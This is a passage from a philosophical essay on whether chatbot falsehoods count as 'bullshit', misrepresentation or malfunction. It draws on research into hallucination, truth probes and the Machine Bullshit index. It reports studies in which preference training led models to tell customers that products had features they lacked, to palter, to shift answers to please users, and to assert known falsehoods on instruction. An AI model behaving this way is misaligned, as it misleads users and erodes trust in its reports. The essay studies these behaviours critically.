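Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead, and Hicks and his colleagues are more cautious about attributing one to ChatGPT. They suggest that it could have something like an intention because its makers developed it by a process similar to artificial selection, which gave it a function. If its main function is to imitate human speech, they argue, then it is trying to pass for something with beliefs and intentions of its own. They also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, because they think we will predict ChatGPT's behaviour better if we treat it as trying to seem like a person than as trying to tell the truth.

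The argument from function can't rest on imitation alone. On a historical account, misleading people is a function of the model only if training kept the behavior that misleads them partly because it misled them. A viceroy butterfly's wing pattern can have the function of misleading birds, because the birds it misled left the butterfly alone. By contrast, a model has no reader to mislead while it learns to predict existing text. The people who later rate its answers normally know that a machine wrote them, so the answers don't earn good ratings by passing for a person's.

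A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. If raters reward answers that sound well checked, a model may gain the function of seeming to have checked the facts, which is close to the shop assistant's pretence. But this would still be a function and not obviously an intention, and we don't say that a butterfly is bullshitting when its markings have the function of deceiving predators.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

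The shop assistant bullshits by telling the customer something. In a 2024 reply to Hicks and his colleagues, the philosopher Sarah Fisher pointed out that a chatbot without intentions may not be telling anybody anything. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without being a request for quiet. And if a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, they can't be literally true or false, so the chatbot can't be indifferent to their literal truth.

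In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have descriptive functions, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs descriptive functions, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still can't be sanctioned.

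The sanction requirement is the more disputable of the two. A colleague who keeps giving wrong directions loses our trust and may care about losing it. We can also stop trusting a chatbot, and its developers can retrain it, but it is unclear whether either counts as sanctioning the chatbot or only as replacing a bad tool.

Another argument that chatbots don't make assertions appeals to respect. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, and we owe respect to anyone who treats us this way. We don't owe language models respect, so they can't be cooperative speakers. But this doesn't yet show that they make no assertions, because swindlers aren't cooperative speakers either, and they do make assertions.

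Williams and Bayne take both sides of this dispute seriously in *Chatting with Bots*. They call chatbots "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion. They reject the idea that chatbots only make assertions on behalf of people. They also reject Mallory's (2023) view, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat a chatbot as a speaker. Marsili, whose position is similar to Williams and Bayne's, argues that a machine's utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

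If assertion comes in degrees, a chatbot might be a bullshitter to some degree. Under fictionalism, it would be a bullshitter only within the make-believe, as a character in a novel can be. Hicks and his colleagues mention fictionalism as a way to keep talking about what ChatGPT's sentences express even if the sentences are strictly meaningless, but it makes their accusation less literal than it sounds.

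Fisher's own solution is to define a kind of bullshitting that requires neither a mind nor an assertion. A model bullshits, in her sense, if it responds to a factual question with content that it hasn't assessed for truth. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It invented a story about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with details such as photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it responded to the same request by saying that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had started to check its answers.

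On her definition, a model stops bullshitting once something checks its answers before the user sees them. The check may rely on poor sources, and the answer may still be false, just as an honest person can pass on a mistake. Hicks and his colleagues disagree, since they think a model uses a database only to make its text more convincing. Fisher's view seems better where a failed check stops an answer from reaching the user, because the source's information about the pond then affects what the user reads, whatever the model's aim. But the November reply doesn't show that anything was checked, since further training could have made "there is no record" a more probable continuation.

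### The company and the user

Even if a chatbot isn't a bullshitter, someone could use it to bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues describe a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The student doesn't care whether the essay is true and wants the marker to think an attentive person wrote it. That is hard bullshit, and the student is responsible for it. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss how people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their own behalf.

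This accounts for the student but not for ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot when Darwin published his book because she wants to know isn't trying to impress anyone, so if the answer is bullshit, the bullshit isn't hers.

The remaining candidate is the company. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argued in 2023 that ChatGPT is bullshitting because of what its designers intended, since the system has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. A company that advertised a chatbot as a source of facts, without caring whether it was one, would fit Frankfurt's description well, but the bullshit would be in the advertisement. A company that works hard to make the answers accurate isn't indifferent to their truth, even if it releases the product too early, though we might call it reckless.

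### Indifference and accuracy

Fisher also questions whether something without a mind can be indifferent. We usually call a person indifferent to something when she could have cared about it. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* similarly objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. Hicks and his colleagues use "indifferent" in a purely negative sense, for anything that produces utterances without concern for the truth. They can define the word that way, but Frankfurt's moral complaint was about people who could have paid attention to the truth and didn't, so it doesn't automatically apply to things that never could.

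Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that a bullshitter ignores the truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive, and chatbots have no such motive. An actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of his lines, but he isn't bullshitting. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to the truth in their effects. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

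Hicks and his colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that likely sentences are true more often than chance would predict, since people are fairly accurate, but they reply that good human bullshit contains some truth too. That is a fair reply if the question is what the model intends, but this may be the wrong question to ask about an instrument. A compass has no concern for north, and we still rely on its readings as long as the needle follows the magnetic field.

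The comparison with a compass works better for some questions than for others. Thousands of people have written about *Romeo and Juliet*, so the probable answer to a question about it is also the true one. Few have written about an obscure lecturer's publications, so a model asked for the title of one of her articles may easily produce a plausible title that doesn't exist, just as a compass beside a magnet points the wrong way. Whether a model's answers track the truth therefore depends on the subject and on how its developers trained it, which makes it hard to sustain the charge of bullshit against every output.

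Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the charge has implausible implications, and that earlier replies by Fisher, by Gunkel and Coghlan, and by Tigard deal with it only partly or not on its own terms. Routledge uses Larry Wright's account of function and Houkes and Vermaas's theory of use plans to explain what language models are for. On the use-plan theory, a model has the function of supplying facts if people use it to look up facts, following a plan that its designers communicated and could justify. A model that people use to write limericks doesn't have that function, so it would be odd to complain that it is indifferent to the truth.

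Other critics think the word is useful if people apply it more carefully. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, holds that anyone who accuses a model of bullshit must understand what bullshit is, how the model works and what it produces. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes judging models by the quality of their outputs instead of by Frankfurt's account. This avoids questions about the model's attitudes, but it gives up Frankfurt's main point, that bullshit can be true.

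Part of the disagreement is practical. Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the term "bullshit" might dissuade students from relying on an untrustworthy technology. Routledge thinks the word shuts down discussion of why students use chatbots so much, and prefers words for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for a confident explanation with no basis.

### An index of indifference

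Frankfurt's distinction suggests testing whether what a speaker says depends on what they believe, as it does for honest people and liars but not for bullshitters. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this idea. It treats language models as agents that have "effective" beliefs and intentions and can therefore bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

To estimate what a model believes, they ask it a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it gives to a statement's being true. They then look at whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true. The Bullshit Index is:

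index = 1 − |*r*|

*r* = (average *p* when it claims "true" − average *p* when it claims "false") ÷ σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the proportion of statements that the model claims are true. The correlation between belief and claim, *r*, is 1 if the model always claims what it believes and −1 if it always claims the opposite. The index is 0 in both cases. If the claims are uncorrelated with the beliefs, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

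Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that each of five vacuum cleaners has a HEPA filter and 0.1 for each of five others. If it lists only the first five to customers as having one, *r* is (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, so the index is 0. If it lists all but one of those it gave 0.1, along with the first five, *r* falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

Liang and colleagues' main experiment used a data set called Marketplace, which contains 1,200 scenes in an imaginary online shop. The customer sees only the prices of three products, while the assistant also has a list of their features. The researchers varied the list entry for whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. They compared small models from Meta's Llama family before and after training on human feedback that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b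 claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. The models' answers to the multiple-choice questions hadn't become correspondingly worse, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. In one scene, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before the training, the model recommended the cheaper of the two that had one. Afterwards, it recommended an even cheaper vacuum cleaner whose filter the list didn't specify, calling it the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement".

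These results are a problem for the claim that a language model is indifferent to truth simply because of how it produces text. The model predicted words in the same way before and after the training, but its claims followed its measured beliefs much more closely before the training. Hicks and his colleagues could answer that the measured belief is only a probability for the next word. The index would then measure how well two kinds of output agree, not whether the model is concerned with the truth.

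The index also misses part of Frankfurt's distinction. A seller might read all ten boxes, tell the truth about the five machines with filters, and lie about four of the others. He is a liar who pays close attention to the truth, yet his index is 0.67, the same as that of the model in the example. A seller who says yes about all ten gets no score, because there are no "false" claims to average. So a high index shows claims depend only weakly on beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the speaker ignored the truth or hid it selectively. The trained model's claims also depended partly on the facts, since it still said yes less often when the feature was listed as missing.

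Liang and colleagues also counted specific kinds of misleading language, all of which became more common after the training. One was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering did nearly twice as much harm to customers' choices after the training as before. But someone who palters has to attend to the truth to know what to leave out, so by Frankfurt's standard paltering is closer to lying than to bullshit. Human judges also had trouble applying these categories consistently. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (2024), Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues had earlier tried to measure bullshit with statistical analysis of text. This method can identify a style of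 writing, but a sincere person can write in that style too.

Liang and colleagues also applied their index to two larger models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, using a new set of 2,400 scenes called BullshitEval. They report values of 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum, but these are hard to interpret. The values come only from scenes in which the assistant had bad news to give, such as a fund's high risks. If a model believed the bad news every time, *p* would hardly vary, and even a frank model could get an index near 1. The paper also prints correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 beside the two values, but the formula would turn these into 0.52 and 0.87. The published values fit only if the correlations were −0.048 and −0.013. Both models date from 2024, and developers have since changed their training methods, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026.

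The Marketplace result may also depend on when customers give their ratings. A customer who rates the assistant before the vacuum cleaner arrives can reward it for saying something pleasant but false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) greatly reduced the problem, according to its project page, by simulating what would happen after the purchase and collecting the ratings only then.

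## False output as misrepresentation or malfunction

Whether or not a chatbot's false answer is bullshit, something in the chatbot may have failed to perform its function. On Millikan's theory, a device that fails may be malformed, or it may be sound but lack its Normal conditions. A kitchen clock that loses ten minutes a day because its movement has worn down is malfunctioning. A grandfather clock on a thick carpet also misrepresents the time, because its case sways with the pendulum, but it isn't malfunctioning, and a repairer would find nothing wrong with it.

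A clock can also show the wrong time while doing what its owner keeps it for. Suppose a publican tries several settings for the clock above the bar, finds that customers leave promptly only when it is ten minutes fast, and keeps it that way for years. The trick works because customers read the clock in the usual way, so the clock does its job by misrepresenting the time. Conversely, a stopped clock is broken but still shows the right time twice a day.

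An invented reference could resemble any of these clocks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT called it "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and dates were wrong. None of the chatbots had searched the web.

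### Falsehoods from true text

Some false answers repeat mistakes in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has learned to predict text should produce other falsehoods even if everything it learned from was true. Their proof compares producing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a sorter, because it gives each statement a probability. The sorter accepts a statement if its probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible false statements), and otherwise rejects it. The proof shows that:

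share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of the pile missorted) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the size of the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the kind of text it learned from. Training on prediction tends to keep δ small. If the model gave these statements too much probability as a group, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce its prediction error.

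Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It therefore missorts the true half of the pile, an error rate of 0.5, and δ is zero. By the formula, at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, of the model's answers will be false. The model will actually name a wrong date 364 times in 365, also about 99.7%.

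The number of facts missing from the training text can be estimated from the facts that appear in it only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 were of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times.

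*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives an earlier version of this bound and mentions lawyers fined $5,000 after submitting invented cases. The newer version also covers models that can answer "I don't know". A model that always gave this answer would state no falsehoods but would predict text very badly.

If a model's function is to supply facts, its failure on a birthday that wasn't in its training text is like the failure of the grandfather clock on the carpet. No pattern in the text could have supplied the date.

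Invented references fit this explanation less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in several places, and the bound predicts few errors for them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the fault may lie in the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If so, an invented title is more like the worn kitchen clock.

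They explain letter-counting mistakes in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, when there is one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as separate letters. A related model that wrote out the letters one by one counted them reliably.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training removes many of these falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models preserves others. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *L* points, then:

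average score for guessing = *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses none, a guess that is 20% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 points on average, and the model should guess only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline when it is high.

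The *Nature* version tested four models on 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. It also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and then declines to answer if it classifies the two answers as inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention any penalty. The shares of wrong answers are approximate and calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the remedy | Wrong, with the remedy |
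|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy greatly reduced wrong answers, but a company that looked only at the share of right answers would reject it for all four models. The models were also overconfident. In another version of the test, the questions offered 75% or 90% of a point for declining, which gives the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a mistake. Without the remedy, all four models scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

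If this kind of marking explains why models guess, the habit persists because of the right guesses, since only those earn points. Guessing therefore has the function of giving right answers even if most guesses are wrong, as with the mostly false alarm calls of Papineau's imagined vervets. A wrong guess fails to perform that function. The publican's clock is different because he keeps it for an effect that it has only by being wrong.

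*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation from incentives. It argues that a model doesn't choose whether to answer because it only ever computes the next token, so incentives can affect the style of its text but not the need to produce text. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more probable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gave models some reward for saying it. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This result suggests that incentives can change what a model asserts, even if the 2025 paper is right about how models produce text.

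*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some falsehoods and that the way models are scored adds more. Kalai and colleagues reply to such claims that falsehoods are inevitable only in models trained purely on prediction. Their example is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers, which could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. But that program would be far less useful than a chatbot, so it doesn't show that a model with a chatbot's range could avoid inventing things. Kalai and colleagues also accept that users rarely say how costly a mistake would be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still guess too much in ordinary use.

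The companies' own 2026 documents measure different things, so they don't provide a single current error rate. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test seems to cover false claims about the model's own abilities rather than facts such as dissertation titles. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, answering factual questions from memory, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower.

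A model that recalls more facts isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when an independent firm tested Claude Fable 5, the model ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

### Signals of truth

A false answer looks more like a malfunction if the model had information that should have prevented it. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a small neural network, used as a probe, could often classify statements as true or false from a model's internal numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that year that a linear probe, which adds up the internal numbers with fixed weights, could do the same. In 2024 Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, among others, showed that such probes could fail on new kinds of statement.

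*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested three methods for separating true statements from false ones across four families of models. It reworded the statements without changing their meaning, and the methods performed worse as the wording moved further from what the models had probably seen in training. This suggests that the signals these methods use depend partly on whether a statement looks familiar.

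Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

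Probes trained on other kinds of truth failed almost completely when the model changed its answer to please someone, scoring only about 0.55. In this test, the researchers asked the model a science question, then repeated it with a biography of a user who had expert qualifications and believed a different answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well, so some signal was present that the narrower probes had missed. Further training seems to have made the signal harder to find. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on this test in the model that had learned only to predict text, but 0.62 in the chat version.

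*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives another reason why a probe can miss a signal. If researchers train the probe only on cases in which the model says what it was asked to say, the probe can't distinguish the truth from the requested answer. It may then fail in other cases, even though the truth can still be recovered from the same internal numbers.

A model may not use a signal that researchers can read in it. Ying and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers along the directions their probes had found. Changes along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in right answers, but changes along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general signal may therefore be like a tree's rings, which indicate past rainfall but don't have that function. If the model prints a falsehood despite such a signal, that doesn't show that a mechanism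 for using the signal has broken down, since the model may never have had one.

### Signals of ignorance

There is better evidence that models use signals of what they don't know. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines questions about people. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to recognisable topics, and traced which features raised or lowered the probability of the first word of the answer. When they asked what sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sportsman. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said "Basketball".

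The researchers then activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. The same mechanism helps explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers, although the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

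This evidence covers only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unknown names didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan, and the researchers often had to make changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Nobody has traced ChatGPT's answer about Kalai's dissertation in this way, so it may have had a different cause.

Other researchers found signals for known and unknown names in a model that had learned only to predict text. The same signals affected whether the chat version declined a question, so later training seems to have given an existing signal a new use. If that training favoured the known-name signal because it let the model answer questions it could get right, the signal may have the function of indicating that the model has an answer. On this view, it misrepresents the model's knowledge when it responds to Karpathy's name. The signal can do this without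 malfunctioning, as a frog's does when a pellet sets it off. The model's answer is a separate misrepresentation, of who wrote the paper.

A model can also be unsure of an answer without showing it. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This might be a malfunction, if the model's sense of doubt was supposed to make it hedge or decline. But if training had rewarded confidence despite that doubt, the model would have been doing what its training selected for, like the publican's clock.

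### One invented title by four standards

The title ChatGPT gave for Kalai's dissertation can be judged by at least four standards, each with a different source. The table shows the verdict under each standard alone.

| Source of the function | What the answer was supposed to do | Misrepresentation? | Malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' stated aim | Give the real title or admit ignorance | Yes | Yes, if the model's weights are to blame |
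| Text prediction | Continue the text as such texts usually continue | No | No |
| Reward from ratings | Do whatever earned past answers high ratings | Only if raters rewarded true titles | Only if raters rewarded true titles and the weights are to blame |
| The public function of assertions | Tell the reader what the dissertation is called | Yes | No |

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI stated a relevant aim in its Model Spec, which ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. By that standard, the invented title is a failure, but it is a malfunction only if the model itself is defective. If the real title appeared often in the training text and the weights stored it badly, the weights are defective. If the designers expected the chatbot to look up obscure titles and it had no access to the web, the failure is more like the grandfather clock's. Nothing in the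 weights alone shows that they are defective, just as a slipping gear alone doesn't show that Kripke's adding machine is defective.

The title can be a success by the standard of text prediction. It sounds like a dissertation title from Kalai's field, and a good predictor gives such titles a fair probability when it doesn't have the real one. A model with corrupted weights might print nonsense instead, which would be a malfunction even by this standard. It might also print the real title by chance, which would be a malfunction without a misrepresentation, as when a stopped clock happens to show the right time.

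If ratings set the standard, whether an invented title is a misrepresentation or a malfunction depends on what the raters did. If they looked up titles and marked down invented ones, the model was supposed to give real titles. If they couldn't tell real titles from invented ones and preferred confident answers, an invented title did what had earned rewards before. The same is true when a model repeats a misconception that its raters share. In such cases the answer is neither a misrepresentation nor a malfunction by this standard, though it is still false as a sentence of English.

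A developer's instruction can have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. If training gave the model the function of following instructions, a false answer that it was instructed to give may be what it is supposed to produce.

The answer misrepresents the dissertation by the public standard, because English speakers use sentences of this form to tell each other what something is called. The words and grammar are in order, so the sentence isn't defective. The public standard applies regardless of what happened in training, so it is enough to make the title false for a reader who trusts it.

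These verdicts can all be true because they concern different functions, and sometimes different things. ChatGPT's sentence is false, its model may be an excellent predictor of text, and the same model may be defective as a source of references. What the designers intended and what the training rewarded are matters of fact, so no one can excuse a false answer just by choosing a function that the model performed well. And even if the model works well as a predictor of text, that doesn't excuse a company that sells it as a source of facts.

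### What would change the verdict

Some of these entries depend on disputed philosophical claims. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's words have no literal meaning, the title is not a misrepresentation by the public standard. If adjusting a single set of weights isn't a form of selection, training a model to predict text may not give it a function of its own, though its designers' aim would still give it a function.

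Other entries depend on evidence that researchers could collect. They could search the training text for the real title. If it isn't there, the model lacked a condition it needed, but if it appears hundreds of times, the weights are probably at fault. Researchers could also reword the question. If the model gives the right title when the question includes the university or the year, it has stored the title but can't always retrieve it.

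Records of the training rewards would show whether invented titles were rewarded as much as real ones. If they were, developers could train a second copy of the model with a penalty for invented titles. If the copy then declined when it had no title to give, but answered as often as before when it had one, this would suggest that the original could also have declined, and that its training had favoured inventing titles over declining.

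Tracing the model's features could show whether a signal of ignorance was active and whether it affected the output. If no such signal was active, the model had no internal indication that the title was a guess. If a signal was active but had no effect, researchers would need to compare earlier versions of the model. If the signal used to make the model decline to answer and lost this effect by accident during later training, that would be good evidence of a malfunction. If it lost the effect because confident answers earned better ratings, the model would be false to its readers in the same way as the publican's clock.
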